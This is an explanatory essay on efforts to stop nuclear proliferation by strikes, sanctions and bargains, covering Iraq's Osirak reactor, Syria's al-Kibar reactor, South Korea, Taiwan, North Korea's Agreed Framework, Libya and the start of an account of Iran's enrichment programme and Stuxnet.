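Eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq, whose army was fighting Iran, did not retaliate. Most governments, including the Reagan administration, condemned the raid. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) recounts how Begin publicly defended it within days. He promised that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, a policy Israelis came to call the Begin doctrine.

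### What the raid delayed

Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. The political scientist Alan Kuperman credits the raid, arguing that it kept Iraq from quickly making a plutonium bomb and forced it to take a slower route through enriched uranium. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Lesson of Osirak* quotes and criticises him.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differed widely. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed at least five years to make enough for one bomb by the CIA's estimate, but less than a year by Israel's.

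All these figures hold only if nobody stopped Iraq. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, while French technicians worked there every day. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France could replace. Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), adds that Iraq had not begun to build the separate plant it would have needed to extract plutonium on a significant scale.

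Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. She writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills for a later, uninspected reactor. That makes the raid look less urgent, but it means Israel was right about what Iraq wanted.

Inspections did not fully solve the problem either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one bomb out of reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The fuel included about 12 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium that France had supplied for Osirak and that remained after Israel destroyed the reactor.

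### What the raid provoked

Saddam had imprisoned his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, but brought him back to work in September 1981, telling him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them". The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reports that Jafar had to agree to work on the weapons programme before Saddam would free him.

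Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he reportedly said. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their factories, according to Reiter.

Reiter also writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He took these figures from Jafar's memoirs and from a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who had fled to the United States. Hamza was a poor witness. Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, called him a "professional liar", and a former inspector who had co-written an article with Hamza concluded that he had begun to exaggerate.

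The Iraq Survey Group gives vaguer but more reliable numbers. The enrichment office that Iraq set up in January 1982 had at most several hundred staff, and the whole programme had several thousand by early 1991. The journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000, which +972 Magazine's *The myth of the Osirak bombing and the march to Iran* repeats at third hand, fits that range. So staff probably did increase about tenfold, but the $10 billion figure is much less certain.

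The timing makes it less clear that the raid caused this growth. Iraq set up the enrichment office within seven months of the raid, but did not take serious steps towards a large nuclear industry until about 1987. By then it had been fighting Iran for seven years, and Saddam wanted nuclear weapons partly because of Iran.

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb by 1991 also differ. Betts thinks Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that spins uranium gas to enrich it) and had made only micrograms of enriched uranium by another method. Iraqi scientists also had unsolved problems with the bomb's design. These problems are Reiter's best evidence that Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had left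 Osirak alone.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. This conclusion fits the evidence better than either Kuperman's account or the claim that the raid delayed nothing. The raid set back a reactor that was not an immediate danger, but afterwards Israel could no longer track the people who might have built a bomb.

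### Bombs and inspectors

In January 1991 the coalition began a bombing campaign far larger than the Israeli raid. When IAEA inspectors reached Tuwaitha that spring, they found that every important building had taken a direct hit in the centre. But the planners had not known about some of the most important sites, and the Iraqis had moved much of the equipment out of the buildings the planners did know about. In 1994 an Iraqi minister asked an American visitor why Americans always attacked buildings.

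| Site | Purpose | Bombing in 1991 | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Main research centre | Devastated | Inspectors searched the ruins and measured the nuclear fuel |
| Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | Enriching uranium with large magnets | Largely destroyed | Iraq dug up hidden equipment and handed it over for destruction |
| Al Athir | Designing and assembling weapons | Damaged | Inspectors learned its purpose, then destroyed it in 1992 |
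| Rashdiya | Centrifuge research | Missed | Iraq claimed the work had been at Tuwaitha |
| Al Furat | Planned centrifuge factory | Missed | Iraq declared it in 1991 |

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, hid most of the programme. The Iraqis admitted that they had been enriching uranium on a large scale only after inspectors seized parts of the magnetic enrichment equipment that summer. In September the inspectors found a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, held them for about six hours and removed some. The rest still revealed much of the programme. By Iraq's own count, the inspectors destroyed 57 buildings and more than 2,400 pieces of equipment.

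The bombing did more immediate damage, but the inspectors could ask questions, follow documents and come back. They also had powers that no inspector had held before the war. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear programme and kept an oil embargo in place until it did. Saddam accepted these terms only after the coalition defeated him, and he still violated them.

### The invasion of 2003

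In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely to rid it of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam had ended Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, and the Iraq Survey Group later found no concerted attempt to restart it.

American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. The State Department's analysts disagreed. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. The Energy Department's specialists doubted it, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

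The agencies had overlooked much of a real programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat that mistake. They also had little new information, because inspectors had been out of the country from December 1998 until November 2002. Iraq had spent years learning what inspectors looked for, so a lack of evidence could mean that it had no programme or that it had hidden one well. Analysts who remembered 1991 tended to assume that Iraq was hiding one. Some of the equipment Iraq was buying for ordinary military and commercial projects could also have helped a centrifuge programme.

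Iraq could have done more to prove that it had disarmed, but its earlier lies made that difficult. Husayn Kamil's defection to Jordan in August 1995 forced the government to hand over documents it had hidden for four years, and after that few people believed Iraqi declarations. In July 1998, after a huge effort to map and neutralise Iraq's nuclear programme, the IAEA (1998) still could not remove every uncertainty.

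Saddam's own aims were another obstacle. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry cites the Survey Group's finding that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. He was also reluctant to give inspectors access to the security services that protected him from coups. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about what the United States would do if he kept the inspectors out.

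The inspectors did return in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Faulty intelligence was only one cause. The Survey Group's head, Charles Duelfer, thought Saddam might well have stayed in power if not for the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which Iraq had no part.

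The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of the danger that Debs and Monteiro identified, in which a state strikes without conclusive evidence and the programme turns out not to exist. The American government had some reason to distrust Saddam's intentions, but his ability to act on them had been shrinking for 12 years. The war and occupation had killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians by the time the Americans left in 2011.

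### Syria's reactor

In spring 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The building held an almost finished reactor that North Korean engineers had helped build. Unlike Osirak, the reactor closely resembled the North Korean one that had produced plutonium for bombs, and Syria had not told the IAEA about it.

The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a site in Syria. American intelligence officials were sure the site was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. After the intelligence mistakes over Iraq, Bush was unwilling to attack on that basis and proposed diplomacy. Olmert refused, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

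Israel did not announce the attack, and its military censor kept Israeli newspapers from reporting it. Olmert's government reasoned that boasting would force President Bashar al-Assad to retaliate to save face. Assad could not complain loudly, because that would have drawn attention to a reactor he had kept secret from the inspectors. Syria said Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions without doing any damage, and Assad later said they had hit an unused military building. The American government published its evidence of the reactor in April 2008, and Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018.

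The secrecy probably helped, but may not have been essential. Israel had openly bombed a camp near Damascus in October 2003, and Syria, whose forces were much weaker than Israel's, had not retaliated then either.

Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found traces of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. For years Syria refused to let inspectors see three other places that might have been connected to al-Kibar, so nobody could be sure that the site was the whole programme. But no sign emerged that Syria was building another reactor.

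### Why Syria did not follow Iraq

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, has said that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after the two attacks. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* rightly disputes this claim for Iraq. Such attacks are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so it is hard to say which differences between the two countries mattered most.

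Each raid hit a single above-ground reactor. Besides Osirak, Iraq had trained physicists, oil money and foreign firms willing to sell it equipment. Syria had far less of all three and depended on North Korea for the design, and its reactor was probably most of its programme. Ramberg's article for the Arms Control Association treats the ability to rebuild as the main difference between the two cases. Braut-Hegghammer likewise suggests that a country in the early stages of a nuclear programme may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. Syria would also have had to hide any new reactor from governments that were now watching for one.

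Israel kept quiet about its strike on Syria, which gave Assad less reason to seek revenge than Saddam had after Begin humiliated him in public. But Saddam told Jafar that he needed a bomb to deter Israel, and he would have had that reason even if Begin had kept silent. Secrecy therefore probably does more to explain why Syria did not retaliate than why it did not rebuild.

Civil war began in Syria in 2011, three and a half years after the raid, and ended any realistic chance that Assad would start again. It can't explain why he didn't do so in 2008. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around al-Kibar. Israeli officials have since pointed out that, without the raid, the group might have taken over a nuclear reactor.

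## Pressure and promises: South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea and Libya

Between 1975 and 2003, American officials tried to talk South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea and Libya out of nuclear weapons. Only North Korea went on to test a bomb. Israel could bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but it had little to offer either government. The United States had more ways to influence South Korea and Taiwan, because it protected both, lent them money and sold them reactors. It had almost no dealings with North Korea or Libya, so it had to offer them something new.

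South Korea and Taiwan were American allies rather than rivals, but a bomb in either country could still have damaged the American position in Asia. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* (1975), White House aides Lodal and Elliott warned that North Korea would press its allies for the same capability, and that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory.

### South Korea's French plant

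In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled the country, concluded that the United States might abandon it, and he secretly began a weapons programme called Project 890. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, suggests that the fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 may have made Park more determined.

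Park needed plutonium, which reactors produce inside their fuel and a reprocessing plant separates. In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract for a small reprocessing plant with the French company SGN, saying it was for research and training. That October American officials told the South Korean ambassador that a year of uninterrupted work there could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

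American officials had begun to piece together the programme in autumn 1974, a few months after India tested a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. In August 1975 they asked South Korea to cancel the plant, and its acting foreign minister refused twice that autumn. South Korean officials complained that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan did not border North Korea.

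In December Secretary of State Kissinger approved stronger pressure. Two State Department officials, Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, listed what South Korea would lose if it went ahead:

- $249 million in American credits for Kori 2, its second American-built power reactor
- any chance of permission to reprocess fuel from American reactors
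- much of its future nuclear cooperation with the United States

France and Canada made these threats more effective. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) explains that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with French missiles. But cancelling the contract himself would have angered the Gaullists in his government, who saw nuclear exports as a source of French independence. So he withheld final approval and asked the Americans to make South Korea cancel. In December 1975 an SGN representative told a South Korean official why the project had stalled.

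South Korea also wanted a Canadian power reactor and had until 26 January 1976 to sign the contract. On 14 January the deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" but needed more time and assurances of American help, according to a cable in the National Security Archive. Sneider insisted that South Korea cancel the French plant first. South Korea then announced that it was postponing the plant indefinitely and signed the Canadian agreement on the deadline, as The Korea Times (2008) reported.

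Kissinger and his Canadian counterpart agreed they had struck a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Project 890 continued for most of 1976. In May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with the country if it insisted on nuclear weapons. Park suspended the project in December.

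*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA study to show that Park had other reasons to stop. The warhead team of about fifty people had quarrelled and made little progress, and he had no immediate need for a bomb. He had also seen signs that the Americans would stay. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers on the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on practice runs near North Korea.

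Park's restraint weakened after President Jimmy Carter took office. In January 1977 Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and he also intended to withdraw American ground troops. That September South Korean engineers resumed work on a long-range missile that Project 890 had designed to carry a warhead. The CIA found no work on the warhead itself in 1978. Carter dropped the troop withdrawal in 1979, and two years later Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped what remained of the programme in order to win President Reagan's support.

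### Taiwan and the informant

In 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, Taiwan's Defence Ministry drew up a plan to produce plutonium. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, helped stop it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But Taiwan later bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one India used, and its scientists worked on reprocessing.

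In 1976 the American ambassador told Premier Chiang Ching-kuo that Washington had "conclusive evidence" that a Taiwanese nuclear institute was seeking reprocessing technology. The cabinet then publicly renounced nuclear weapons and reprocessing, as the Taipei Times (2007) reported from declassified papers. International inspectors were already visiting Taiwan's reactors, but American officials did not think that was enough. They sent their own experts and pressed Taiwan to end its reprocessing work. They also sought to ship used reactor fuel to the United States so that Taiwan could not extract plutonium from it.

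The National Security Archive found that the United States had to confront Taiwan secretly in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwanese officials resisted even though they depended on American protection, and Washington could not be sure they had stopped. At the start of 1979 Carter broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan to recognise the government in Beijing, and the defence treaty lapsed a year later. This gave Taiwan another reason to want a bomb, though it still relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel.

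In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate plutonium. According to an American document in the National Security Archive, the plant was meant to let Taiwan build a device within a few months, presumably before Beijing or Washington could intervene. This would have made Taiwan a threshold state, able to build a bomb quickly without having done so.

The United States knew about the plan because Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of Taiwan's most senior nuclear engineers, was a CIA informant. In January 1988 the CIA moved him to America. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the programme. Taiwan stopped building the plant and shut the research reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) noted that March.

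Few countries depended on the United States more than Taiwan did. Yet twelve years after Taiwan publicly renounced reprocessing, American officials still needed a spy to learn that it was breaking its promise.

### The threats nobody sees

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions has most of its effect before a nuclear programme begins. Sanctions have a poor reputation, and they failed to stop Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after the United States cut off aid in 1979 and again in 1990. Miller considers such failures misleading because they don't show the programmes that the threat prevented.

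Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and seven of them depend heavily on American trade, loans or protection. If all ten expect sanctions, those seven never start a weapons programme. The other three start anyway and continue after the United States sanctions them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show three failures in three attempts, even though the threat of sanctions prevented seven programmes.

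Statisticians call this a selection effect. Miller argues that it began in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American threats credible. Since then, he says, only inward-looking governments with little to lose have pursued nuclear weapons. His evidence includes the South Korean and Taiwanese cases and a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000.

South Korea and Taiwan had already started their programmes, so Miller needs to explain why threats still worked against them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he argues that threats can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea fits this well. Hayes and Moon report that Park's staff saw that Israel still received American military aid although it was suspected of building a bomb, and concluded that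 Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb too.

Miller's argument is hard to test because a government deterred from starting a programme leaves little evidence that it changed its mind. Many of the states most vulnerable to sanctions were also American allies, and may have held back because they felt protected. Bell et al. (2023) credit a wider set of American policies, including persuasion, bargains and control over civilian nuclear energy. Still, the threat of sanctions explains why two protected allies gave up programmes they had started, which protection alone does not.

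### Why a threat needs a promise

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's interest in the bomb between 1954 and 1969. He found that American protection alone did not end that interest. The United States also had to threaten to withdraw its protection and promise to keep it if West Germany complied.

Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50* that an ally in a dangerous place wants a bomb as insurance because it cannot be sure that its protector will still be willing to fight for it in twenty years. This is a commitment problem between allies. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, including some that hosted large numbers of American troops.

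A threat without a promise has the opposite problem, because an ally that expects to lose its protector whatever it does has more reason to build a bomb. Korda (2018) concludes that relying on either tactic alone encourages an ally to hedge. This is consistent with South Korea resuming missile work in 1977, after Carter announced that he would withdraw the troops.

Gerzhoy's theory doesn't specify how much reassurance is enough. Miller points out that West Germany's interest revived when the Johnson administration dropped a plan to share control of some nuclear weapons with its allies, although American troops stayed. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) doubts that coercion mattered as much as others assume and gives more weight to an ally's economic and technological dependence. The South Korean case partly supports him. The government gave up the French plant when it stood to lose loans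 and reactors, but Park suspended the rest of the project only after his officials heard that it threatened the alliance.

### North Korea and the strike that Clinton did not order

North Korea had no American loans or protection to lose. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors found that it had probably separated more plutonium than the roughly 90 grams it declared. When they asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

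In May 1994 North Korean engineers began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon, mixing them up so that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The rods held enough plutonium for four to six bombs. The CIA thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two more.

Defense Secretary William Perry had his staff prepare a strike on Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. The planners were confident they could destroy the reactor and the reprocessing plant without spreading much radioactive material, but they could not promise to destroy any plutonium that North Korea had already hidden elsewhere.

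The main obstacle was North Korea's army. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. That May, Perry and the military chiefs told President Bill Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, not counting civilians. General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in South Korea, thought a full war could kill a million people.

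These were estimates for an all-out war, which a strike might not have started. Kim Il-sung, North Korea's ruler, would have known that he was likely to lose such a war and, with it, his government. But Clinton could not count on Kim to hold back. North Korea had already said that it would treat even United Nations sanctions as an act of war, and one of its negotiators had threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". North Korea could deter an attack by threatening an American ally, much as the Soviet Union had done with its army in Europe before it had a bomb.

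Perry favoured sanctions and sending more troops rather than an immediate strike, although he feared that North Korea might attack while the reinforcements were arriving. On 16 June Clinton was discussing the troops with his advisers when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter, who was there as a private citizen, said that Kim was willing to freeze the programme. Kim died three weeks later, but his son, Kim Jong-il, continued the talks.

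### The Agreed Framework

American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It called for the two sides to exchange concessions in stages:

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freeze the reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, store the 8,000 rods and let inspectors monitor the freeze | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and begin to ease trade restrictions |
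| When much of the first new reactor was complete | Account fully to inspectors for its past plutonium | Deliver the reactor's key nuclear parts |
| As the new reactors were finished | Send the rods abroad and dismantle the old plants | Complete two power reactors, with 2003 as the target date |

The new reactors were to be light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons and would have depended on imported fuel. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and both governments said they would move towards normal relations.

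The stages partly addressed the commitment problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because neither side had to meet all its obligations before the other did anything. But until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, North Korea would keep its old plants and the plutonium in the fuel rods, and the United States would not learn how much plutonium North Korea had already hidden.

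Less than three weeks after the signing, the Republicans won control of Congress. Many of them considered the deal a reward for blackmail, and the administration struggled to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. South Korea and Japan agreed to cover most of the cost of the reactors, estimated at $4.6 billion. Builders broke ground only in 1997 and poured the first concrete only in August 2002. The United States kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000.

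North Korea caused delays as well. It objected to reactors of South Korean design. In September 1996 one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while returning for agents it had landed, and South Korea then held up work on the project. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. It also put off the inspections that could have settled how much plutonium it had already produced.

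Meanwhile, North Korea was seeking a second route to a bomb. By the late 1990s it was obtaining centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who had helped build Pakistan's bomb and then sold the technology abroad. The Framework did not mention uranium enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 agreement with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment plants.

### The collapse

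In January 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", together with Iraq and Iran. That summer American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was trying to build an enrichment plant. In October James Kelly, a State Department official, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about it. The Americans reported that a senior North Korean had admitted the programme, but North Korea later denied it.

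The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries from December. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods stored since 1994 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The yield was under a kiloton, far less than the Nagasaki bomb's, so the test was probably a partial failure.

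### Eight years, or a deal that could not last?

The best argument for the Agreed Framework is that it kept North Korea from making much more plutonium. The reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon stood idle for eight years, with inspectors living nearby. North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could together have made enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year, and by 2002 they had decayed too far to rescue. When the deal collapsed, North Korea had no more separated plutonium than it had in 1994. The United States had spent roughly $400 million on the arrangement, far less than the war its commanders had described would have cost.

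Supporters can also point out that the Bush administration contributed to the Framework's collapse. It stopped the oil, which gave North Korea a reason to end the plutonium freeze, and within about a year North Korea had the material for several bombs. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb would probably have taken it several more years, and in 2007 American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that it had been building a large enrichment programme.

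Critics argue that North Korea never intended to give up the bomb. It was buying centrifuges while still accepting American oil. It also kept the rods and its engineers, so it could end the freeze whenever it chose. The final stage would have required it to give up its main source of influence over the United States and then rely on American goodwill. Some American officials reportedly doubted that the final stage would matter, since they expected the North Korean government to fall before the reactors were ready.

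The critics were right to suspect that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, though the 2002 evidence probably overstated its progress. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. The Framework would therefore probably never have ended the programme. But the freeze had value even if North Korea meant to cheat, because enrichment alone would have given it a smaller and later arsenal than enrichment and plutonium together. The freeze lasted eight years, and neither government used that time to settle the quarrel that made North Korea want a bomb.

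### Libya gives up

Colonel Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, wanted a nuclear weapon from early in his rule but never had the engineers to build one. From the late 1990s he bought centrifuges from Khan, and then a warhead design. By 2003 his scientists had got only a few machines running, and much of the equipment was still in crates.

In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys contacted British intelligence to offer talks about the country's weapons. In October Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. British and American experts soon gained access to Libyan sites, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In early 2004 American aircraft and ships took away the centrifuges, the uranium gas and the warhead design.

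President Bush presented Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes as a result of the Iraq war, and the timing suggests that fear played some part. But Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on it in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, which killed 270 people, and its economy needed foreign oil companies. The nuclear programme Gaddafi offered to trade away had been expensive, but it was going badly and was still far from working.

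Libya is a partial exception to Miller's argument, because it had already started a nuclear programme and gave it up while under sanctions. But the United Nations had imposed its sanctions over terrorism, and suspended them in 1999 after Libya handed over two suspects. The remaining American sanctions kept out the companies that Gaddafi wanted back, so Libya had more to gain from a deal than North Korea did.

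The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Western oil companies returned, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, visited Gaddafi. No country promised to defend Libya's government. Gaddafi later complained that the rewards had been too small.

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, and his forces advanced on the rebels in Benghazi. In March the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and their allies began bombing his army. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

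### What North Korea made of it

On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm the country before attacking it. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency named Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi as rulers who had lost power after giving up their nuclear programmes.

The comparison also affected negotiations. In April 2018, President Donald Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong-un, Kim Jong-il's son and successor. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said that month that he had the "Libya model" in mind, meaning that North Korea should hand over its nuclear programme quickly, before the United States eased sanctions. North Korean officials answered that their country already had nuclear weapons, whereas Libya had only been starting out. When Vice President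 Mike Pence said that North Korea might end like Libya if Kim made no deal, a senior North Korean diplomat called him a "political dummy". Trump cancelled the meeting the same day, but he and Kim met in June.

North Korean officials had a reason to use this argument even if they did not believe it, since it made their refusal to disarm look sensible. Their country had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan uprising, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them. Gaddafi probably would not have had a working bomb by 2011 even if he had kept his programme. Western governments intervened because of a civil war, and their promises in 2003 did not oblige them to stay out of one.

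The Libyan case is hard for later negotiators to answer because Gaddafi kept his side of the bargain, and eight years later the governments that had negotiated it helped to overthrow him for a different reason. An American president can sincerely promise not to attack but cannot promise that no future crisis will change a successor's mind. A contributor to a roundtable by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, notes that presidents find it tempting to abandon commitments made by the other political party.

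South Korea and Taiwan faced this problem too, but the United States had its own reasons to keep protecting them. American troops stayed in South Korea, so an attack there would have killed Americans. The United States had no comparable interest in the survival of Gaddafi or Kim, so a written assurance would have been worth less to either.

Later offers to North Korea therefore had to include something it could keep or take back if relations soured. At his second meeting with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, while keeping his weapons and his other plants. Trump wanted more, and the talks ended without a deal. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. The later American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which had no bomb, gave would-be nuclear states another reason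 to distrust a bargain.

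## Iran: sabotage, sanctions, a deal and war, 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, south of Tehran. Israel, the United States and the European powers spent the next 24 years trying to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Between them, they sabotaged its centrifuges, cut off its trade, made a deal with it and bombed it. Iran still has no nuclear weapon, but international inspectors no longer know where its most highly enriched uranium is.

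Iran got its first centrifuges from Khan, who also supplied Libya and North Korea. Iran was working on a warhead too. Eric Brewer, a former White House official, writes that it halted this work in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack (Brewer (2026), *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*). American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq. From then on Iran hedged, collecting the skills and materials for a bomb without building one.

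### Measuring the distance

Governments judged the danger by Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent.

The early stages take most of the effort. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for every useful one. At 3.67 percent there are 26 left, and at 60 percent fewer than one. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, and the standard formula gives roughly these totals for making it:

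- from natural uranium, 5,400 units
- from uranium at 3.67 percent, 1,500 units
- from uranium at 60 percent, 60 units

The exact numbers depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. Iran's oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, does about 0.9 separative work units a year.

### Sabotage

In 2010 computer security companies discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had reached the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists later reported that the United States and Israel had built it together, and that American officials hoped it would also persuade Israel not to bomb the plant.

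Inspectors' counts suggest that Iran had to remove about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. It replaced them within months, and the plant produced at least as much enriched uranium in 2010 as before. Officials in President Barack Obama's administration still estimated that Stuxnet had set Iran back 18 months to two years. The estimate has some support, because Iran had about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and did not pass that number until early 2011. But Iran's IR-1 centrifuges also broke down often on their own, so Stuxnet probably accounts for only part of the pause.

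Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. A fifth scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attached to his car and became head of the country's atomic energy organisation within three months. The killings may have frightened some scientists away from the work, but they had no visible effect on the number of centrifuges.

### Sanctions and the centrifuge count

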